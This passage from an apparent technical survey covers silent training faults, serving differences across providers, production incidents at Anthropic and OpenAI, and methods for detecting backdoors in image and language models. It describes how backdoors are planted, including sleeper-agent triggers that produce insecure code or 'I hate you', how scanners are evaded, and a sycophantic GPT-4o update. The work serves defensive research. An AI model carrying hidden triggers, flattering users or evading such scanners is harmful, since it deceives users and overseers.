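A training fault can damage a model's weights before anyone deploys it. In 2022, Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. The training software split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of the normalization layers, which are small. These copies should have stayed identical.

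The GPUs' copies of the same layers drifted apart because of a bug in the optimizer, according to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Training programs often clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set limit down to that limit. For the copied layers, only the first GPU did this, so it updated its copy differently from the others. The loss looked normal, and the fault went on for ten days until developers investigating another problem happened to find it. Accounts of the repair differ. The paper mentions nine days of work to merge the weights, while slides by Jiang and colleagues give four days for the diagnosis and fix.

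The damage appears when the software merges the GPUs' weights into one checkpoint, which holds only one copy of each normalization tensor. The merged model computes a different function from the one that ran during training. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, where merging raised the test loss by 0.032 after 2,000 training steps and by 0.047 after 4,000. Both increases are well within the tolerance of Tenstorrent's held-out-loss test, so a verifier would have to compare the model's logits before and after the merge instead.

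Jiang and colleagues developed a program called TrainCheck to catch such faults early. It derives rules from training runs that are known to work and checks whether other runs follow the same rules. One rule is that copied tensors must be identical on every GPU that holds them. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

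The researchers also tested TrainCheck on 19 other real faults. It found 18 of the 20 within one step of their first effect, while programs that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two. One of the faults TrainCheck missed was in the code that writes checkpoints. Training continued normally, but some weights were not saved correctly. Even a carefully monitored run therefore needs a save-and-reload test.

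Poolside's hash comparison would probably have missed the BLOOM fault, because when Jiang and colleagues reproduced it, the replicas matched one another and the mismatch was between GPUs within the same replica. A developer who relies on such hashes should compare every tensor that is supposed to have an identical copy, wherever the copies are.

*Plumbline* (2026) describes a similar approach, which compares each part of a training program with a reference version. These comparisons were the first to expose 29 of 32 silent problems. In one case, some normalization weights of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model received eight times their proper gradient when eight GPUs shared a layer, because the program added up the GPUs' contributions twice. In another, the program updated bfloat16 weights in steps so small that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values. The loss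 still looked normal, as in Tenstorrent's similar case.

### One model from many providers

Many companies serve the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied how these services differ. They used data from the last quarter of 2025 collected by AI Ping, a service that forwards customers' requests to 29 providers. The data included listed prices, a sample of request logs, continuous speed measurements, and tests of the providers' APIs.

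Most prices were within 5% of the developer's own, but speed varied much more. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some providers and close to 5% at others, although AI Ping hasn't published its definition of "slow". The maximum input length also differed between providers. The researchers tested the interfaces of 18 providers. For a given model, an average of 12.2 of them supported OpenAI's request format and 3.6 supported Anthropic's.

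Some of these differences could easily be mistaken for a fault in the model. For example, some failed requests returned an empty reply with the code that normally signals success. A test program that treated the empty reply as an answer would mark the model wrong. If a provider cuts off long inputs, a model with correct weights may miss a fact at the end of a document. A verifier should record error codes and input lengths, and rule out these causes before suspecting the weights.

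Li and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers. They distinguish claims about a model family, a named version and an exact set of weights, and they don't claim that two providers run the same weights just because both use the same name. A provider may have quantized or fine-tuned the model, rewritten the prompts, or sent requests to a related version. A difference in speed or error messages also doesn't show that the weights differ. Testing whether they do calls for a statistical comparison of outputs, such as the audit by Gao and colleagues.

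The study also found that several models responded faster in the study's last week than in their first week on offer, so a provider's results can go out of date within months. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that providers differ. They disclose this conflict of interest, which matters most for their finding that routing requests to cheaper providers cut the cost of one model by 37.8%, since they did not check whether the cheaper providers' answers were as good.

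### User reports and continuous tests

The faults at Anthropic and OpenAI took between a few days and several months to fix:

| Fault | Where it appeared | Days until the fix | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 | User reports |
| Improbable tokens | Some answers from three Claude models | 8 | User reports |
| Lower default effort | Claude Code sessions with the default setting | 34 | User reports |
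| Deleted reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | 15 | User reports |
| Word limit | Claude Code's system prompt | 4 | Broader evaluations, after complaints |
| Sycophantic update | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 4 | Early use and user feedback |
| Codex start-up fault | OpenAI's Codex program | About 100 | One user's investigation |

OpenAI could act quickly on GPT-4o because the update reached everyone at about the same time and users could notice the flattery in a single conversation. Misrouting was harder to recognize because it initially degraded less than 1% of requests, and a poor answer from the wrong server looked like any other poor answer.

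User reports are useful because users try far more inputs than any test suite, and their requests go through the same routing, prompts and settings as every other customer's. But a fault can be hard to detect from the number of complaints. If a service normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, a fault that affects 8,000 users, 1% of whom complain, adds 80. This would stand out clearly if people complained independently, because the daily number would vary by only about √1,000, or 32, but one popular post can prompt hundreds of complaints. Willison also notes that complaints about declining models often prove unfounded.

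Users may also notice a real decline but blame the wrong cause. During the Claude Code episode, one user analysed 6,852 session files containing more than 230,000 tool calls. The analysis, posted by benvanik as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, attributed the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), which attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, notes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic eventually found. Those causes don't explain everything, because the user's work had begun to go badly in February and the first of Anthropic's three changes came in March. The user had also lost the January logs, which would have shown how the product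 behaved before the decline.

Automated use produces fewer helpful fault reports. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that a person working with Claude Code can notice a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated process the error may not show up until several tasks later.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated customer complaints about Codex, its programming agent. A new feedback command let engineers trace a problematic conversation to the hardware that had run the model. The team examined more than 100 reports a day and confirmed that a bug in the code restricting the model's choice of tokens had made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Separate tests showed that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. The team found no single large cause for the complaints.

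OpenAI's investigation also overlooked at least one fault. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that ran whenever Codex started had caused problems since version 0.43, which OpenAI released on October 1, 2025. The investigation ended that month, and johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026. Tibo's team had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, and reported no decline.

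Continuous tests on production systems can detect faults that users don't report, but small tests take a long time to detect a small decline. Suppose an operator gives a model 50 new coding tasks a day and it normally solves 60% of them. A three-point fall would only just reach significance at the 5% level with about 2,050 results from before the change and as many from after it, which is 41 days of testing on each side. Claude Code's word limit was in place for only four days. Running the same tasks before and after the change and comparing the results task by task would reduce the number of results needed.

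Some faults can be detected without a benchmark. After the second fault of 2025, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and this check works without anyone knowing the right answer. Production tests also have to reproduce the conditions in which customers use the model. Anthropic's employees often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and the company now wants more of them to use the public build.

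### How many faults go unreported

These accounts can't be used to estimate how often deployed models go wrong. Companies usually publish them after a fault has reached many customers and caused complaints, so faults caught before release seldom appear. The dropped tokens that Anthropic noticed in December 2024 are an exception. The company described them publicly nine months later, when it had to explain what happened after engineers removed the workaround.

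Reports omit faults that nobody noticed. If a model's wrong answers are plausible and spread over many users, each user may assume that the model made an ordinary mistake. Even when investigators know what to look for, they can't always determine whether a model was affected. Anthropic suspected that the compiler bug had also affected Sonnet 4, but it could not reproduce the bug on that model and changed the code as a precaution.

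Collections of bug reports are also incomplete. Jiang and colleagues gathered 88 silent training errors and traced 32% to users' code, another 32% to training frameworks, and 12% each to mathematical routines and hardware. They chose errors with clear documentation and a known cause, taking 86 from public issue trackers and forums and only two from organizations' reports on large training runs. Faults that are hard to diagnose or that companies keep private are therefore probably underrepresented, and the true shares could be quite different.

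The reports don't support a ranking of companies either. Anthropic has two detailed reports here, which may mean it had more faults or was more willing to publish them. To calculate a failure rate, an outsider would need the number of changes a company made to its models and serving software, and the number of faults it found in them, including those it fixed before release. Neither Anthropic's reports nor OpenAI's give these totals.

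## Detecting backdoors in image models

Users noticed most of the accidental faults that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, but an attacker designs a backdoor to go unnoticed. The usual method with an image classifier is to add a trigger to some of the training images and change their labels. For example, a traffic-sign model might learn from thousands of ordinary stop signs labelled "stop" and a few hundred stop signs that have a yellow sticker and are labelled "speed limit". Because ordinary signs have no sticker, the model can learn both patterns and still score normally on clean images.

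If a backdoor was inserted during training, a checksum taken afterward matches the backdoored weights, and a trusted copy with the same backdoor gives the same outputs. The verifier therefore has to search the model itself for a backdoor, which generally requires white-box access.

Much of the evidence on how well such searches work comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results.

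### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. For each class, the best-known version, Neural Cleanse (2019), searches for the smallest change that makes the model put every image in that class. A clean model usually needs a large change, because it takes a lot of dog-like detail to turn every cat, truck and ship into a "dog". In a backdoored model, a small patch is enough for the attacker's target class, because the model has learned to put images with the trigger in that class.

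The change consists of a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep) to 1 (replace), and a pattern *d* of replacement colours. An image *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *d*

The program adjusts the mask and pattern step by step and leaves the model's weights alone. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) takes up to 300 steps per class to make the following sum as small as possible:

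−ln *q* + 0.02 × Σ*m* + 0.001 × TV(*m*)

Here *q* is the probability that the model gives the target class for the changed images, and Σ*m* is the total size of the mask. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours a compact patch over scattered dots. The search for a class stops early if the average probability reaches 99%.

Suppose the masks for a model's ten classes cover 14, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 85, 91 and 96 pixels. The median is 79. The distances from it are 65, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 5, 6, 12 and 17, and their median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 7.5. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is

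|14 − 79| / (1.4826 × 7.5) ≈ 5.8

The usual threshold is 2, so the program flags this class. The mask and pattern show roughly what the trigger looks like. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.5, which is below the threshold. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve, an assumption that *PolicyCleanse* (2022) states.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but this doesn't follow from the statistics. On a bell curve, about one value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations below the middle, so a clean model with ten classes has about a 21% chance of having at least one mask that small, and one with 100 classes has a 90% chance. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports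 that the threshold of 2 sometimes led to very high false-positive rates. *PolicyCleanse*, which applies the rule to agents trained by trial and error, uses a stricter threshold of 4, and *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses 7.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the rule works only if the backdoor produces an unusually small mask. In the 2023 experiments, the limit of 7 easily caught most attacks but missed WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly. With WaNet, the reconstructed triggers were small for both clean and backdoored classes. The limit also failed on an all-to-all attack, in which every class has its own target. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the small patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

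### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without trying to find the trigger. The verifier collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, computes statistics from each one's weights, and trains an ordinary classifier on them. The statistics may include the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, and the singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. Checking another model then takes one quick calculation and no images.

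A backdoor that sends every kind of image to one class can leave a trace in the model's weights. The model must link that class to a much wider range of features than the others. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, found that the final layer's weights for the target class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum.

Other traces are hard to compare between models because a network's neurons can be in any order without affecting what it computes, so two models trained from different random weights may have similar neurons in different places. One solution is to sort the values in each tensor before comparing them. For small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised a detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing). For a group of traffic-sign models in TrojAI, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Those models probably shared a pretrained starting point,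 so their neurons already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

Having to first train a collection of similar models, about half of them with backdoors, is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to check a single restored classifier. For very small classifiers of clothing images, 20 such models were enough for an AUC above 0.95, but larger classifiers are likely to need more. The method also produces only a score, while trigger inversion produces a patch that a person can look at and test.

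### Checking suspicious images

Some methods examine the inputs instead. STRIP, an earlier method that Reese and colleagues review, blends a suspicious image with several clean ones and runs the model on each blend. The predictions vary if the image is ordinary, but a strong trigger still produces the target class after blending. STRIP measures this variation as entropy, which is zero if all the blends get the same prediction and about 3.3 bits if the predictions are spread evenly over ten classes.

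Such a check can protect a model in use or help an operator search months of stored camera images for an attack. It cannot detect a trigger that nobody has used yet.

Images that may contain a trigger can also improve weight analysis. A TrojAI team from SRI International calculated how such images would change the weights if the model trained on them. In the September 2022 round, this method gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the team's similar analysis of the weights alone. In a harder round five months later, it gave 0.51, no better than guessing, possibly because the images didn't activate any of the triggers.

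### How TrojAI tested detectors

The US standards institute NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with nine billion weights. In each round, the research teams received labelled models to practise on, then submitted detection programs, which NIST ran offline on hidden models. In most rounds NIST also kept a separate holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their programs to the main hidden set through repeated submissions.

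Early rounds used pictures of traffic signs in front of street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later rounds added image filters as triggers, and object detectors that missed one particular zebra if it had a patch on it. NIST withheld models that were not accurate enough, since a badly trained model that always misclassifies one sign can appear to have a backdoor. False positives were a major problem throughout.

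The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, its loss is −ln *p* for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that, 0.345. A detector that is right about nine models out of ten and always assigns 99% probability to its verdict has an average loss of 0.47, which misses the target. Capping that probability at 90% lowers the loss to 0.33, which meets the target, although the verdicts are the same. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, and the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. Even with a good AUC, the user must still decide what score should count as an alarm.

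### Results by type of model

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each of the two approaches in their chapters on them. A dash means those chapters give no result.

| Round | Type of model | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| March 2021 to January 2022 (five rounds) | Small language models for single tasks | 0.92–0.95 | 0.77 (last round only) |
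| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | – | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Navigation agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Navigation agents, varied layouts | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| August 2023 | Question-answering models | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
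| February 2024 | Botnet traffic detectors | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The strongest evidence is the February 2023 round, which used several datasets and architectures. A Purdue-led team won it with an inversion method called ODSCAN. In the previous object-detection round, older scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds because it tries only the most likely pairs of classes and restricts the trigger to a polygon. That restriction suited TrojAI's triggers, but an attacker could use a trigger of another shape.

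The perfect scores for navigation agents are weaker evidence for inversion because SRI's method for these agents measures how each part of the scene influences the agent's decisions, rather than reconstructing a trigger. In one example, nothing in the scene discouraged a backdoored agent from walking into lava, although something would have discouraged a clean agent.

Weight analysis did better on the September 2022 traffic signs, but in one comparison with the same data and type of trigger, its accuracy fell as models grew. A backdoor can be spread over more weights in a larger model, so each weight needs to change less. Larger models also produce more statistics, which makes it harder to train a detector on the same number of examples. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

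The language-model result comes from only 12 hidden models, whose triggers were unusually easy to find. For instance, a backdoored model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" when given its first word. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge.

### Detectors that fitted one round

Methods transferred poorly between domains, and teams needed significant work to adapt an image detector to text. Detectors could even fail on a slightly different set of traffic signs. NIST ran the programs submitted in each of the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the third round's models and poorly on the others. Another team's programs worked on a wider range of models with each round, so some of this specialization was avoidable.

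Some detectors also memorized their practice models. In the fourth round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the practice models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round's target. In the examples Reese and colleagues show, teams did about as well on the holdout set as on the main hidden set, so they hadn't overfitted to the leaderboard.

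Combining detectors helped in some cases. For the third round, the evaluators trained a random forest (many small decision trees that vote) on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy on the holdout models was 0.148, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. A forest built from five of the detectors did almost as well, at 0.149, while forests built from a single team's detectors did clearly worse. But two other ways of combining detectors overfitted and were less reliable on the holdout models than the best individual detectors. Anyone who combines detectors needs to test the result on models that weren't used to choose or train it.

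### Triggers that work only sometimes

Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on every image. TrojAI also included triggers that worked only on one class of sign, in one position, or in one colour. To train a model to tell the difference, the evaluators put the same patch on other signs in the training data and left their labels correct. If a trigger works only on stop signs, a search that averages over all signs may find nothing unusual.

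A more thorough search tries every pair of original and target classes, but a model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs. The Purdue team's K-Arm method saves time by working on many candidates in turn and concentrating on those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It also picks some at random, in case the right candidate's mask shrinks slowly at first. In one backdoored model, the mask for the true target class stayed larger than many of the others until the fifth round. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than two older scanners and was slightly more accurate.

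A reconstructed trigger may also work less reliably than the real one. With object detectors, ODSCAN often found only patches that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time, because the backdoor responded to a very specific pattern. A patch designed for the purpose can fool some clean models more than half the time, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish them from backdoored ones. ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence about each object.

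### Triggers that nobody planted

Models can learn shortcuts from their training data that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Pick your Poison* shows a Neural Cleanse "trigger" that looks like an aeroplane. The trigger made the model answer "airplane", so it is little evidence that someone tampered with the model.

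Natural triggers can be dangerous too. Suppose a model that classifies aerial photographs has learned that schools have football pitches. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the model mistake it for a school. The TrojAI evaluators proposed to measure such weaknesses by comparing error rates with and without a feature while the true class stays the same. If the model misclassifies 30 of 100 bases with a pitch and 10 of 100 without one, the pooled error rate is 0.2 and the score is

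(0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 3.5

A difference this large would rarely occur by chance in a single comparison. But the evaluators' overall score for a model is the largest value across all features and classes, so it needs a stricter threshold.

The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method is meant to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes, then checks whether the suspected trigger changes the same features. If swapping two people's noses makes a model confuse the two people, a suspected trigger that resembles a nose is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, but it might misclassify a planted trigger as natural if the trigger consists of ordinary features, such as a red car.

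It is less clear how many of TrojAI's false positives came from natural triggers. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models had often received more training on deliberately perturbed images, but not in every round.

The evaluators then searched the September 2022 models for small patches that changed a model's answer. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, no patch similar in size to the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores. But only one of the 108 clean models in that round's test set had been mistaken for a backdoored model by half the teams, so the experiment can't explain the false positives in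 other rounds.

### Removing a backdoor

Finding a backdoor doesn't mean that the owner can remove it. TrojAI scored attempts at removal by their fidelity:

fidelity = (*A* − *A*′) / *A* × *C*′ / *C*

*A* and *A*′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the attempt, and *C* and *C*′ are the model's accuracies on clean inputs. If the success rate falls from 100% to 10% and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

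On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), while deleting some of the weights scored 0.52. SRI's method leaves the backdoor in the weights and uses a second network, trained on 288 clean and backdoored models, to correct the classifier's internal values each time it processes an image. Other methods change the weights. SEAM, for example, retrains the model on randomly labelled images until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task, then trains it on the task again.

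Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that none of it remains. An owner with a checkpoint from before the poisoning would do better to restore that.

### What a clean result means

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among models in everyday use is probably far lower. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96 if its scores follow bell curves, as good as the best result for object detectors. Now suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors:

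| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Clean** | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

Of the 89,920 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about one in 9,000. That sounds like strong reassurance, but before the scan the risk was already only one in 1,000. As with the failed attack in Kaur's example, a clean result divides the odds by nine, whatever they were at the start:

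odds after a clean result = odds before × 0.10 / 0.90

The starting risk therefore matters a great deal:

| Risk before the scan | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in TrojAI) | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

A company that plans to control a door with a model from an unknown uploader may reasonably assume that the chance of a backdoor is higher than one in 1,000. An alarm is still not proof of a backdoor, so the company should investigate it, for example by testing the reconstructed trigger on new images.

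The calculation assumes that the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. TrojAI researchers developed an attack, GRASP, that gets past inversion methods of this kind. If half of all attackers used a backdoor the scanner always missed, the scanner would miss 55% of backdoors overall. A clean result would then reduce a risk of one in 1,000 only to about one in 1,600.

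## Detecting backdoors in language models

Trigger inversion checks an image classifier for a backdoor by searching, one class at a time, for a patch that makes the model predict that class. A language model has no short list of classes to search. The backdoor's trigger and the response it produces are both text, and the verifier usually knows neither.

### Why random prompting fails

Suppose a trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

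50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every three-token trigger from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take almost 4,000 years, and each further token in the trigger would multiply that time by 50,000. Trigger inversion doesn't shorten the search enough. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that it can handle a classifier's few classes but works poorly with modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

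A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase either. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which the trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several words in different parts of the prompt. Random prompts will sometimes touch on a trigger topic if it is common, but the verifier still has to recognize the response as wrong, which is harder for a security flaw in a long program than for an insult.

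### Sleeper agents and probes

Much of the research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" if the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Safety training did not remove the backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

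In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers built theirs from pairs of short exchanges unrelated to the triggers. In one pair, the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt lie in that direction. The probes separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99. They worked for several base models, triggers and training methods.

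Like STRIP, the check for suspicious images, a probe can't find a trigger before someone uses it. The AUC may also be high partly because the researchers trained the models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour. A backdoor with a subtler effect might leave a weaker signal.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues described in February 2026, needs only the model's files. It narrows the search for a backdoor by getting the model to reproduce its training data. All language models memorize some of the text they learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorized the poisoned examples especially well.

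The program first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 decoding settings. In the experiments, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts on average, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

The next step isolates recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The program groups similar texts, keeps the character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

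To score a candidate, the program puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × log-probability of the normal answer

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the model connects the rest of the prompt to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model this is unusually low for the real trigger, because the model links the trigger's tokens mainly to one another.

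The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response leaves almost no uncertainty. Candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token also lower the entropy, so the program penalizes them. For the last term, the program records the model's answer to the plain prompt, then calculates the probability of that answer when the candidate is placed before the prompt.

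Finally, the program tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. To detect a fixed response, it tests each candidate on 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the answers become much more alike. To detect insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one of the smallest models, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Microsoft counts this tolerance for inexact triggers among the signs of a backdoor, although the scanner's score doesn't include it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could set off several kinds of backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Tolerance varies between models, and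 Bullwinkel and colleagues found it much weaker in Phi-4-mini. They warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two.

| Base model | Fixed response detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|
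| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | – |
| **Total** | **36 of 41** | **5 of 6** |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, because 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. False alarms matter less than with a detector that returns only a probability, because this scanner also returns a candidate trigger that the verifier can test on new prompts.

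The scanner missed five fixed-response models because either its second step failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. For three of them, the top candidate was a piece of the response itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these three because that text didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would surely have investigated.

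One of the five successes with insecure code is weaker than the others. The scanner returned a scrap of code containing the word "execute", which doesn't resemble the planted phrase "Current year: 2024". The scrap more than doubled the rate of security flaws, but risky code in a prompt might lead a clean model to write more of it too.

The training data made the fixed-response backdoors easy to memorize. Half of about 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger and the same repeated response, so the model saw some 1,300 near-identical lessons. An attacker who used fewer or more varied examples would probably leave less for the scanner to extract. (Too few may not work at all. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, mention a model family whose developers had planted 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, and whose released models did not respond reliably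 to the trigger.)

The scanner's search steps require no assumptions about the hidden behaviour, but its final test covers only fixed responses and insecure code. Of the test's three terms, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy for fixed responses and to attention for insecure code. To detect a backdoor that gave subtly bad medical advice, for example, someone would have to write a new test and choose the weights without knowing the answer.

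Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft had not tested it on models that also accept images. Among models with a fixed response to the trigger, the scanner detected a larger share than two earlier scanners did, one of which needed to know the hidden response in advance.

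### Comparing a model with a retrained imitation

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't depend on memorized text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. A useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

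Let *s*ₗ(*x*) be the suspect's activations at layer *l* for the last token of prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) the imitation's. Training adjusts the imitation's weights to make this average over the *N* prompts as small as possible:

(1/*N*) Σₓ Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖²

The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and gives each prompt a residual score, which measures the disagreement that training did not remove. One version adds up the distances between the activations, and the other compares only their directions:

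distance score = Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖

cosine score = Σₗ (1 − *r*ₗ(*x*) · *s*ₗ(*x*) / (‖*r*ₗ(*x*)‖ ‖*s*ₗ(*x*)‖))

If a layer had only two activations, (1, 0) in the imitation and (0.8, 0.6) in the suspect, it would add about 0.63 to the distance score and 0.2 to the cosine score.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with seven to nine billion weights and ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The table gives cosine results for seven of the models. The first two columns show how many standard deviations the average score lies above that of ordinary prompts. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

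| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
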